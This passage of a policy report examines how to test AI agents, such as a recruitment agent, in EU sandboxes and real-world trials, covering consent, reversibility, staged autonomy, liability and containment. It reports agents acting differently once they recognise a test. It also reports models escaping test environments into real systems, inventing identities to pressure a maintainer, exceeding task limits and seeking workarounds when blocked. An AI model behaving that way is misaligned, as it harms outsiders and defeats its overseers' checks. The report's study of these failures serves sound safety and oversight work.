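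A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 per cent of those runs and 34 per cent of the others. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 53 and 57 per cent respectively. The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But if the recruitment agent reacted as strongly, a test that it recognised as a test would understate its failure rate almost fivefold.

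However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which might explain why results differ so much between models.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent's behaviour worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reconstruction of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, describes an agent that decided its office task was an artificial test of capability and then went beyond the task's limits to solve it. However, the researchers doubt that awareness was the main reason for the bad behaviour they saw.

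The evidence from the AISI accident gives providers reason not to dismiss such failures on the grounds that the agent "knew" nobody was at risk. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the accident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators still count bad behaviour as important evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation. Testers should therefore record a failure if the recruitment agent sends an unapproved rejection, even if it reasoned that the candidate was probably invented.

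Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The testers can make the test less obvious by adding newsletters and spam to the inbox and giving the invented applicants ordinary spelling mistakes. They can use the tool that Li and colleagues released to check how easily models recognise the testers' own tasks as tests. They can also repeat peralice's experiment on the recruitment agent. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning, but a small one would not prove that the agent behaves the same way when it believes the applicants are real.

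Looking inside the model, as Anthropic did, would give better evidence, but a national authority testing a rented model normally can't do that. Even developers with full access are unsure how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

A supervised test should sometimes end without a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable. A sandbox authority should likewise be willing to withhold a verdict in an exit report, even though the start-up will have hoped for something to show customers.

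### When the agent changes after the test

Test results describe only the version of an agent that was tested. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut much less often than Fable 5.1 and responded far more strongly to the sentence about a benchmark. If the start-up's supplier replaced the old model with the new one, 30,000 clean runs with the old model would not establish the same bound for the new one, and the count would have to start again.

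Changes other than a new model can also do this. The start-up may edit the agent's instructions, let it search the web for candidates, or sell it to a hospital after testing it on office jobs. Repeating the full test after every small edit would be excessive, so the parties need a rule for what to rerun. After a change of wording, they might rerun every task the agent previously failed, plus a few hundred new ones. A new model or tool would require the full test.

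The new tasks are important because developers repair an agent by studying the cases it failed, so it will do better on those cases afterwards. The testers should keep some tasks hidden from the start-up and replace any that it has seen.

In the street-camera example by Buscemi and colleagues, the company goes through three rounds of testing in six months and a final evaluation in the eighth month. Each round uses a recorded version of the same test specification, so the team can compare results as it changes the product. An agent built on a rented model may be running on a different one by the eighth month. The final results should come from the version the start-up intends to sell, and the exit report should name that version and list the changes that would invalidate the results.

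### Which failures could a test find?

A test with a few hundred to a few thousand runs should find faults that occur often. For example, it would very probably detect an agent that obeys hidden instructions in a tenth of manipulated CVs, regularly guesses instead of asking, or loses track of its bookings after an error.

A supervised test should also find many faults in the software around the model, and a single failure is enough to show some of them. For example, if the mail system sends one rejection that no recruiter has approved, the approval step is broken.

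This suggests that it is better to prevent some rare failures than to try to count them. The start-up can have the mail system block any rejection that lacks a code only a recruiter can issue. The testers then examine the mail system, which is ordinary software and much more predictable than the agent. They still have to check that recruiters don't issue codes without reading, but they no longer need 30,000 clean runs to show that the agent rarely sends a rejection on its own. However, no permission setting can stop an agent from ranking a good candidate ninetieth.

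Small biases in ranking are easy to miss, although they can affect many people. Suppose the agent invites 20 per cent of one group to an interview and 18 per cent of an equally qualified group. If the testers compare separate sets of applications, they need about 6,000 from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They need fewer if they submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, but that test won't detect bias related to schools, career breaks or writing style.

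A sandbox test couldn't rule out harmful acts that occur once in several thousand tasks, unless it included tens of thousands of varied runs. It also couldn't rule out failures that depend on a situation nobody thought to include, or that appear only when the agent takes the applicants to be real. And a test in an invented office can't show what real applicants will try once they know an agent is reading their CVs.

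## Can an agent be tested on real people and live systems?

Invented applicants only do what their author thought of. To learn what real applicants do, the start-up has to let its agent email real job seekers through a live mail system. The AI Act allows such testing before release under conditions, but these suit a system that gives advice better than one that acts, and in 2026 agents under test reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

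### Three legal routes

A company can run a real-world test inside a sandbox if the sandbox plan provides for one. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* also allows tests outside a sandbox for high-risk systems in the listed uses, such as recruitment, and the 2026 amendment extended this to some regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* allows them for vehicles, aircraft and certain other products, but only in member states that choose to adopt a framework for such tests. The new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

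Under Article 60, the company writes a real-world testing plan that sets out its aims and methods, who will be exposed to the system and where, how long the test will last, and how the company will monitor it. The plan goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, provided national law allows tacit approval. An agent could then start writing to job applicants before any official had read the plan. The authority can still demand information and inspect without warning. It can also suspend, end or change the test after a serious incident or if the company breaks the conditions.

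| | Inside a sandbox | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Company and authority agree the plan | Authority approves, or stays silent for 30 days | Company and authority agree the plan |
| Registration in an official database | Yes | Yes | Not required by the Act |
| Time limit | Authority may waive it | Six months, plus six more if the company gives notice and reasons | As under Article 60 |
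| Informed consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of people vulnerable through age or disability | Authority may waive it | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight by qualified people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible decisions | Yes | Yes | Not required by the Act |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Article 60a probably omits reversibility because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. National frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection, so each state has to decide which safeguards will replace reversibility.

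### Which conditions apply inside a sandbox?

The EU AI Act's *Article 76* requires authorities to verify that tests inside sandboxes comply with Article 60, and lets them waive only the time limit and the protection of vulnerable people. A company could easily assume otherwise, because the headings of Article 60 and of Article 61, on consent, limit both to tests "outside AI regulatory sandboxes". Consent also seems to be necessary inside a sandbox. Article 76's paragraph on sandboxes refers only to Article 60, but Article 60 itself requires consent "in accordance with Article 61". A later paragraph of Article 76 also lets authorities stop or change a test that doesn't meet the conditions of both articles.

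The 2026 amendment also settled whether a sandbox project needs two plans. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the real-world testing plan should form part of the sandbox plan. Since both sides must agree on that plan, approval by silence should rarely matter. It might still matter where the sandbox operator is not the market surveillance authority, as could happen in Czechia, where the standards agency is to run the sandbox. The market surveillance authority might then have to approve the test separately, and could do so by not replying.

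The preamble to the Commission's detailed rules, which Europalov reproduces, sets a further limit for products covered by Article 60a. It allows real-world tests of these products in a sandbox only to the extent that the laws on vehicles, aircraft and so on incorporate the AI Act's requirements.

The largest gap is for agents that aren't high-risk. Article 60 does not cover them, and the Act contains no other procedure for testing them on the public outside a sandbox. The maker of an office agent can probably release it to a few customers as a pilot. If the maker instead volunteers for supervision in a sandbox, the agent would arguably have to meet the conditions on consent and reversibility, because Article 76 refers to "AI systems" in general.

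The recruitment start-up is in a similar position until the high-risk requirements begin in December 2027.

### Who has to consent?

The EU AI Act requires informed consent from every "subject" of a real-world test, defined as a natural person who participates in the test. Under *Article 61*, the company must first explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. Subjects can refuse, or withdraw later, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage.

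Job applicants are clearly subjects of the test. Someone who needs work is unlikely to feel free to refuse if refusing means not applying, so the employer would have to offer another route in which a recruiter reads the application and the applicant has the same chance of an interview. Those who agree will know about the test, and few of them are likely to hide instructions in their CVs. A real-world test may therefore reveal less about manipulation than the start-up hopes.

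Withdrawal can also distort the results, because subjects may demand the deletion of their personal data. Suppose the agent treats six of 300 applicants badly, a failure rate of 2 per cent. If four of the six withdraw and the testers delete their records, two failures remain among 296 applicants, and the rate appears to be 0.7 per cent. The testers should keep an anonymous count of failures that remains after such deletions.

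Agents also deal with people who never applied. The recruitment agent might ask a former manager for a reference, or write to a colleague whose address appears in a CV. It is unclear whether someone who receives an unexpected email "participates" in a test. If so, the company needs that person's consent before the agent's first message, so the agent can write only to a list of people who have already consented. If not, the Act's rules on consent and withdrawal don't protect that person. A company whose website the agent visits can't be a subject because it isn't a natural person, so it has to rely on other laws, such as those against unauthorised access.

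Article 60 contains a possible model for protecting bystanders. Where asking for consent would make a law enforcement system impossible to test, the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterwards. An authority could write the same two safeguards into the plan for anyone the recruitment agent might encounter. The plan could allow the agent to read public web pages but not submit forms, and require a recruiter to send any messages to outsiders.

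### Actions that nobody can undo

People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A recruiter can discard a ranking and start again, but an agent's actions are harder to reverse. The employer can cancel an interview. It can also withdraw a rejection, but the candidate may have accepted another job by then. It may be able to recover a payment only if the recipient cooperates. If the agent sends a candidate's medical history to a stranger, the employer can't undo the disclosure.

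The better reading seems to be that an agent under test may prepare an irreversible action, such as a payment, but a person must complete it. A company might argue for a looser reading, in which the payment is merely the consequence of a decision that the company can always revoke, but this would leave the word "effectively" with little meaning.

Delays can make some actions reversible. A bank can hold each payment for 24 hours, and a mail server can hold each message for an hour, so that a person has time to cancel them. This only works if someone checks the queue. The delay also changes what the company is testing, since an agent that negotiates by email will behave differently when every reply leaves an hour late.

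### Widening a test in stages

A real-world test can start small and give the agent more independence in stages. The recruitment agent could begin with one employer and 50 consenting applicants, drafting messages for a recruiter to send. It might then send interview invitations itself, while a recruiter still approves every rejection. More employers could join later.

Spending limits work similarly. If an agent buys office supplies with a card that the issuer caps at €50 per order and €500 in total, it cannot lose more than €500 on that card. The issuer has to enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. The cap doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a €5 order that discloses an employee's home address.

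Having a person approve each action protects well when there are few actions. When there are many, people stop reading them, and an agent that can tell its actions need approval may also behave differently once they don't. The testers should record every action the agent proposed, including those the recruiter stopped. Otherwise, if the recruiter catches the agent's mistakes, the agent will look ready for the next stage when it isn't.

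The upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* clean runs also gives a rough guide to how quickly to increase the number of unsupervised actions. If the agent takes *k* unsupervised actions after *n* clean ones, the expected number of harmful actions is at most about 3*k*/*n*. After 300 clean actions, a further 300 could include about three harmful ones, and a further 3,000 could include about 30.

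To keep this figure at three, each stage can be only as large as all the previous ones together. Starting from 300, the total doubles to 600, 1,200, 2,400, 4,800 and 9,600. Counting the first, these six stages would take the full year available outside a sandbox if each lasted two months. Inside a sandbox, the authority can waive the time limit, which for agents may be the most useful legal difference between the two routes. The calculation assumes that every stage is clean and that the agent and its tasks stay the same. If the harm is the disclosure of medical records, three cases are too many, so the recruiter should keep approving those messages however well the agent has done.

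### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Several organisations have found that a test can easily affect outsiders. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were trying to complete a test of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), they reached internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and that OpenAI found evidence that the model's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must not depend on one another.

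The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

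In the most serious of the three incidents, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its accident sooner, noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July and containing the incident within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI knew of no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious security incident", Pinsent Masons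 reports. It changed its testing procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

Google followed on 18 September, disclosing that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after misidentifying them as part of the exercise, Soares reports.

These were hacking exercises, in which the agent is supposed to break into something, and the Anthropic and AISI tests ran without the usual safeguards. A recruitment agent is much less likely to do anything similar. But in two of Anthropic's three cases, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. A recruitment agent that can't open the calendar might likewise look for another way to book the interview.

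The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a sandbox test with a few thousand runs would probably have missed it. In the AISI test, where the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, the rate was about 8 per cent. The two figures come from different tasks and models, and most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection. Still, the difference is a reason to worry more about agents with open internet access, which a real-world test gives them.

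An authority also cannot count on an agent to stop when it leaves the permitted area. Of Anthropic's three models, one identified its target as real and continued in all four of its runs. Another identified its target as possibly real, then concluded that it was not. Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic thinks even that one went too far before stopping.

### Who pays for the damage?

Participants in a sandbox stay liable for damage to third parties under Article 57(12), and Article 60 makes the provider liable for damage during tests outside a sandbox. The protection from fines doesn't affect this liability. Neither article sets up a compensation scheme. Both refer to ordinary EU and national liability law, so an injured person has to find a suitable claim there.

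Many such claims depend on fault. If the recruitment agent discloses an applicant's medical history, the start-up may reply that it followed a plan that a public authority had agreed to. It is an open question whether this shows that the start-up took enough care. A court could accept the plan as evidence of care, but it would be unfair if the start-up's agreement with the authority reduced the rights of an applicant who had no part in it.

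EU product liability law does not generally require victims to prove fault, but it may be hard to apply to tests. As Gianmarco Gori pointed out to Soares, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether it should be enough that an AI company did not want the accident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. A company might also argue that it had not yet put its product on the market, since the AI Act does not treat a proper real-world test as a market release. That rule applies only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a court would not have to extend it to liability.

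When a provider tests with an employer, the two must sign an agreement on their roles and responsibilities. The agreement can divide the costs between them, but it does not bind an injured applicant. The supplier of the underlying model is normally not a party to it.

A valid claim is worth little if a ten-person company cannot pay it. The compulsory insurance that Ahern suggests would help. Spending caps and small user groups would make this insurance easier to obtain, because insurers can price a limited loss more easily. Some losses, such as a missed chance at a job, have no obvious price.

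### What containment should an authority demand?

Companies can only report incidents that they notice, so an authority should look at monitoring before reporting procedures. Soares writes that officials in Brussels admitted OpenAI had also failed to file a report required under the AI Act after its models left a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public code repository.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the agent runs in an isolated environment with no connection except to the model, and the testers verify this before every evaluation. Beforehand, they have the model itself look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision. They also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents tend to look for other routes when it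 can't. The instructions state the limits as orders, such as not to use the internet, instead of claiming there is no internet. During the run, a monitor that has been given the limits alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent crosses them.

Anthropic wrote these practices for hacking tests, and a small recruitment project doesn't need to apply all of them in full. A real-world test also can't be completely isolated, because the agent has to contact real applicants. The authority should instead ask for tight limits on whom and what the agent can reach. The mail server would deliver only to people who have consented, and the agent's network connection would reach only listed sites. The agent's passwords would work only for the test and expire when it ends.

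These limits should be enforced outside the agent, by systems it cannot change, and should not all depend on the same setting. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If the start-up's list of permitted addresses contains a mistake, a separate monitor should still detect an email to a stranger.

Officials can check much of this in an afternoon with little knowledge of AI. They can ask the company to have the agent email an unlisted address that the authority controls, and see whether anything arrives. They can repeat the stop-button test on the live mail server. They should also ask who is on duty at night if the agent runs then, and who would phone an affected outsider. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. When it published its account that Thursday, it was still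 trying to reach one of them.

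## What have other supervised testing programmes found?

Britain and Singapore have supervised the most informative tests of AI products outside the AI Act. Britain's medicines regulator has published measured error rates, though mostly for systems that write or classify and leave any action to a person. Singapore has admitted several agents to testing but published few numbers about them.

Two other programmes offer little evidence so far about how AI systems behave. The reports from Norway's data protection sandbox are mainly about legal questions. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI system prescribes medicines while physicians reduce their review in stages, but the pilot is only two months old. An authority could widen a real-world test of an agent in similar stages.

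### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a British sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four finished. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more products, chosen from 51 applications. None of these 11 products was clearly an agent. They included a tool that answers doctors' questions, software that drafts medical notes, and a system that looks for cancer in tissue images.

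Participants agreed a test plan with the regulator and then worked in up to three settings. In the simulation setting, experts discussed scenarios in a workshop. In the virtual setting, the company ran its product on prepared data. In the real-world setting, the product ran where people would normally use it, but its output played no part in patients' care. This is more cautious than real-world testing under the AI Act, where a system's decisions can affect people as long as somebody can reverse them.

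Four of the seven products in the second phase went only to workshops, so the programme produced fewer measurements than readers might expect from the number of participants. At one workshop, experts heard that a product called Octopath detected 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did. The organisers used this figure, which did not come from testing in the Airlock, as an illustration to start a discussion about how to judge software that detects more than its human reviewers do.

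MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) reports that the regulator helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods. The companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests themselves and analysed the results.

### A cautious assistant for doctors

The pilot's clearest measurement came from AutoMedica, whose SmartGuideline software answers doctors' questions about treatment. It retrieves passages from official British guidelines, and a language model writes an answer based on them. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which. Reviewers checked 436 answers from each and found hallucinations, meaning plausible but unfounded content, in 23 of ChatGPT's answers and none of SmartGuideline's.

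A blind comparison with a clear count of hallucinations is better evidence than most sandboxes produce, but the difference in safety is smaller than it looks. The reviewers classed 12 of the 23 hallucinations as broadly correct information that did not match its source and only seven as factual errors, though some answers fell into more than one category. Finding no hallucinations in 436 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent, by the usual calculation for rare failures.

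Strict safety rules also left an earlier version of SmartGuideline unable to handle small changes in wording, so it gave no answer to 35 of 413 questions. The later version failed to answer five of 436. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

The MHRA reports that these omissions carried no clinical risk, since they gave the doctor no information to base a decision on. That is debatable for a doctor in a hurry, and the same reasoning would be wrong for many agents. If a recruitment agent skips an application without reporting it, the applicant loses the chance of a job.

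### Simulated and real consultations

TORTUS AI's product listens to medical consultations and drafts notes, which a clinician must check before filing. It was already in use in British healthcare when the company joined the second phase. TORTUS AI wanted to know how often a note contains a statement that has no basis in the consultation and could influence a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. It also tested one filter that removes unsupported statements and another that blocks improper instructions users type into a free-text box.

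For the real consultations, the company built what it calls a shadow run. The system processed the same transcripts again with the safeguards switched on or off, which let the company measure what its product would have written under other settings. Nobody used or stored the additional notes, and patients received their normal care.

The table gives the share of notes with at least one such statement:

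| Filter for unsupported statements | Filter for improper instructions | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 10% | 20% |

The simulated consultations were misleading in two ways. They made the instruction filter look useful, because the testers had given every consultation a prompt designed to change the system's behaviour. Real clinicians rarely attempt this, and only 15 per cent typed anything into the box. In the company's statistical analysis, the filter had no significant effect on real notes. The simulation also made the fully protected product look better than it was, with problems in 10 per cent of simulated notes compared with 20 per cent of real ones.

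Makers of recruitment agents should therefore test their safeguards on ordinary applications as well as manipulated ones. A filter for hidden instructions may still be useful, since job applicants have more to gain from manipulating an agent than doctors have from manipulating their own notes.

The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that the first filter had a large effect. TORTUS AI used another AI model, GPT-5.2, to classify whether each unsupported statement could matter, based on criteria the company had written. It had hoped to develop the criteria with experts at the workshop and have clinicians apply them, but the workshop did not get that far. The model flagged a statement that ruled out exposure to asbestos, which could steer a doctor away from diagnosing the right lung disease, but it also flagged routine advice to seek help if symptoms got worse. TORTUS AI also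 has a commercial interest in showing that its filters work.

Even so, MHRA has published a failure rate for a product already on the market, which is rare. TORTUS AI had certified the product itself in the lowest risk class for medical devices. It concluded that some of the notes took the product into a higher class, but did not propose a failure rate that should trigger reclassification. The regulator repeated the figures for real consultations in its own report and recommended guidance on how companies can keep such products within their intended purpose.

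### Replacing the underlying model

NHS England's tool summarises patients' hospital notes using another company's model. To prepare for a change of model, NHS England ran the tool on invented patient records with an older and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude, and compared the scores.

To score completeness, clinicians wrote questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answered each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. If the notes contained an answer and the summary did not, the summary had left out something the clinicians considered important.

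The same method would work for a recruitment agent that summarises applications. Recruiters could ask whether the candidate has a driving licence or can start in March, and check whether the answers stay the same when the model changes. NHS England found that automated scores can detect a change in behaviour but need calibration and clinical judgement.

### When reviewers start to agree with the system

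Many of the Airlock products relied on a person to catch mistakes, and one pilot project tried to measure whether people keep doing so. Newton's Tree, a British company, built a dashboard that tracks how often hospital staff agree with an AI system's reading of chest X-rays. A rise in agreement could be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

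The company compared readers at hospitals in Glasgow and Leeds. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. But the four readers in Glasgow were all trainees, and they did some of their sessions at night or early in the morning. In Leeds, three of the four readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked during the day. A single reader could also have caused much of the change in Glasgow. The analysis was unfinished, and the detailed account says only that the result "may suggest" automation bias.

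The executive summary of the same MHRA report makes a stronger claim, stating that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital and naming fatigue and time pressure among the causes. Someone who read only the summary would think the evidence was considerably stronger than it is.

An authority could use similar monitoring for the recruitment agent, by recording how long recruiters take over each draft rejection and how often they change one. A fall in either would be a useful warning that recruiters may be checking less carefully, but it may also mean that the agent has improved. Planting a few errors among the drafts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

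The Airlock also hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the second phase. Participants were very satisfied with the programme and valued the open discussion with the regulator, but they found some workshops too theoretical and wanted more technical AI expertise in the team. Technical experts thought testing should last six to 12 months, but the whole engagement lasted six months. This feedback is useful for designing sandboxes, but participants' satisfaction does not show that their products became safer.

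### Outside testers in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot in which outside firms tested organisations' generative AI applications. It paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Every application had to be live or heading for launch. The testing firms had to run technical tests on the complete application, because the foundation did not consider it enough to check the paperwork or the underlying model.

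The published lessons are mostly about how to test. Ready-made benchmarks rarely suited the application being tested, so most testers used data specific to it. Many used AI models as graders, but participants warned that these must be carefully designed and compared with human judgement. Testers also found that the final output may not show where a fault began, and the foundation considers it necessary to check an agent's intermediate steps. For the recruitment agent, this means checking what it extracted from a CV before checking how it ranked the candidate.

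These conclusions deserve some weight because practitioners drew them from real projects. But the foundation's summary contains no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how well the applications performed or how much they improved.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, continues the work. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The testing firm Asenion examined one of the latest, SAVOS, a hiring product that its maker, impress.ai, describes as agentic. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes an earlier project that set out to test whether a scoring system disadvantaged people by sex, race or a combination of the two, using the terms of a New York City law. Both projects show that a public programme can organise outside tests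 of products very like the recruitment agent.

A count of the "agents" in a sandbox may include products that only answer questions. For example, AI Verify Foundation lists a project by the property company CDL and the tester Knovel Engineering as an evaluation of AI agents, but what seems to be the same project appears in its account of the summit as a test of an internal chatbot that managers use to look up trends.

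In May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. This addresses a weakness of outside testing, since a company can choose a tester that lacks the skills to find faults in its system. European authorities may face the same problem if they leave testing to contractors.

### Programmes that tested agents

Singapore has also run a sandbox specifically for agents. *AI Agents* (2026), by the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes a roughly four-month project that three government bodies launched with Google in August 2025. The agents operated computers by looking at the screen, much as a person would. Their jobs were to check government websites for faults, test the safety of chatbots, and help people apply for social assistance.

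In the website test, the organisers planted inactive pages, filler text and incorrect addresses, and the agent identified them correctly. The organisers could check its work because they knew where the faults were, and an authority could test many agents the same way. The other two results are vaguer. CSA reports that the agents tested chatbots reliably, though not without errors, and were able to guide applicants through complicated forms, but its summary gives no error rate for either task. Even a small error rate would matter for social assistance, where a family could lose its benefits because of an incorrect answer on a form.

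The organisers identified hidden instructions as the most prominent security risk and noted that reading screenshots may not be accurate enough for pages crowded with information. These points are credible, but Google helped to run the trial and has an interest in selling agents.

The best figures on agent safety come from government testing outside sandboxes. AISI reports on a joint exercise that tested agents built on two models in several languages. In its best language, one model passed about 57 per cent of the safety tests and the other about 35 per cent. The highest pass rate in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks was about 99 per cent. The set of tests was small and the two exercises used different tasks, so the gap does not measure exactly how much riskier agents are. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model will behave as well as an agent as it does in conversation.

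The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic office and customer service tasks without leaking data. Some agents completed the task but mishandled the data. Similarly, a recruitment agent might book every interview correctly but copy one candidate's medical details into another's invitation, and a test that counts only completed bookings would not detect the leak.

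### Financial sandboxes and their results

Financial regulators have begun to admit agents to their programmes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI in real financial services. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation. According to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*, the first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander and had technical help from the testing company Advai. The second group began testing in April 2026, and its projects include payments by AI agents (Financial Reporter, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, 2026).

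Testing an agent that makes payments would provide strong evidence about agent safety, because testers can count payments to the wrong person or above the agreed limit and easily check them against a bank's records. The FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, a few months before the deadline for the EU's sandboxes.

Research on the older financial sandboxes has mostly measured commercial success. In its 2017 report on lessons learned, the FCA found that about 90 per cent of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40 per cent had received investment during or after their tests. The FCA had no comparison group for these figures, so it is unclear how many of the firms would have done equally well without the sandbox.

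A better study is *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, a 2020 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues tracked the funding of British financial technology firms before and after they entered the sandbox, and compared them with firms that did not enter. Firms that entered raised 15 per cent more capital afterwards, relative to the others, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that the sandbox gave investors better information and reduced the cost or uncertainty of regulation.

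This is fairly good evidence that a sandbox helps young companies raise money, but it provides little evidence about whether their customers are safer. Investors pay for expected growth, and a product can grow quickly while harming some of its users. A faster launch could increase the harm if the product has a fault that testing missed. The FCA also reports a 49 per cent rise in applications for its sandbox and a related service, which shows that companies want to take part but provides no evidence about faults in their products.

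To find out whether sandboxes improve safety, researchers would have to compare complaints, customers' losses or enforcement cases at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. For agents, they could compare harmful actions per thousand tasks after release.

### The problem with volunteers

Even that comparison could mislead, because companies choose whether to apply and authorities then choose among them. Suppose 100 companies each make one recruitment agent. Agents from the 50 careful companies fail in 1 per cent of tasks, and agents from the 50 careless ones fail in 5 per cent. If 20 careful companies and five careless ones enter a sandbox, their agents will fail in 1.8 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 3.4 per cent for the 75 agents outside. The sandbox agents will appear almost twice as safe, even though the sandbox hasn't improved them.

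Selection can also make results look worse than usual. The AI Airlock looked for products that raised difficult regulatory questions, so its participants may have had more problems than ordinary medical software. The 39 per cent figure for TORTUS AI's unfiltered notes is therefore a poor estimate for other companies' products, which may be better or worse. One of the five companies in the Airlock pilot did not finish, and Spain's pilot ended with one system fewer than it had selected. If companies tend to leave when their tests go badly, the published results will be too favourable.

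An authority with more suitable applicants than places could choose some of them by lot. Researchers could then give the same hidden tests to the agents that got in and those that did not. Any systematic difference would come from the sandbox, since chance decided who entered. With ten agents in each group, researchers could detect only a large effect, so several countries would need to combine their results. Authorities may dislike lotteries because they want a varied group of participants, but they could draw lots within groups of similar applicants.

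A simpler option is to test each agent on entry and again on exit, using new tasks of the same difficulty. This shows whether the agent improved during the project, but not how much it would have improved anyway. TORTUS AI's design is better for judging a particular safeguard, because it compares the same product on the same consultations with the safeguard on and off. The regulator's choice of company cannot explain the difference between the two sets of results, although it may limit how far the finding applies to other products.

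### What the EU's sandboxes could copy

The most useful results came from a few practical features, and none of them required a regulator to suspend any rules. The AI Act permits all of these features but guarantees few of them:

| Feature | Where it helped | In the AI Act's sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Testers from outside the company | Singapore requires them for every application | Optional; the company may run all the tests |
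| Comparison with another product, or with a safeguard switched off | AutoMedica and TORTUS AI could show what their safeguards changed | Only if the sandbox plan includes it |
| Runs on real cases without real effects | TORTUS AI found faults that its simulation understated | Possible, but data protection law applies |
| Monitoring of human reviewers | Newton's Tree found a possible sign of over-reliance | The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no method for measuring it in a sandbox |
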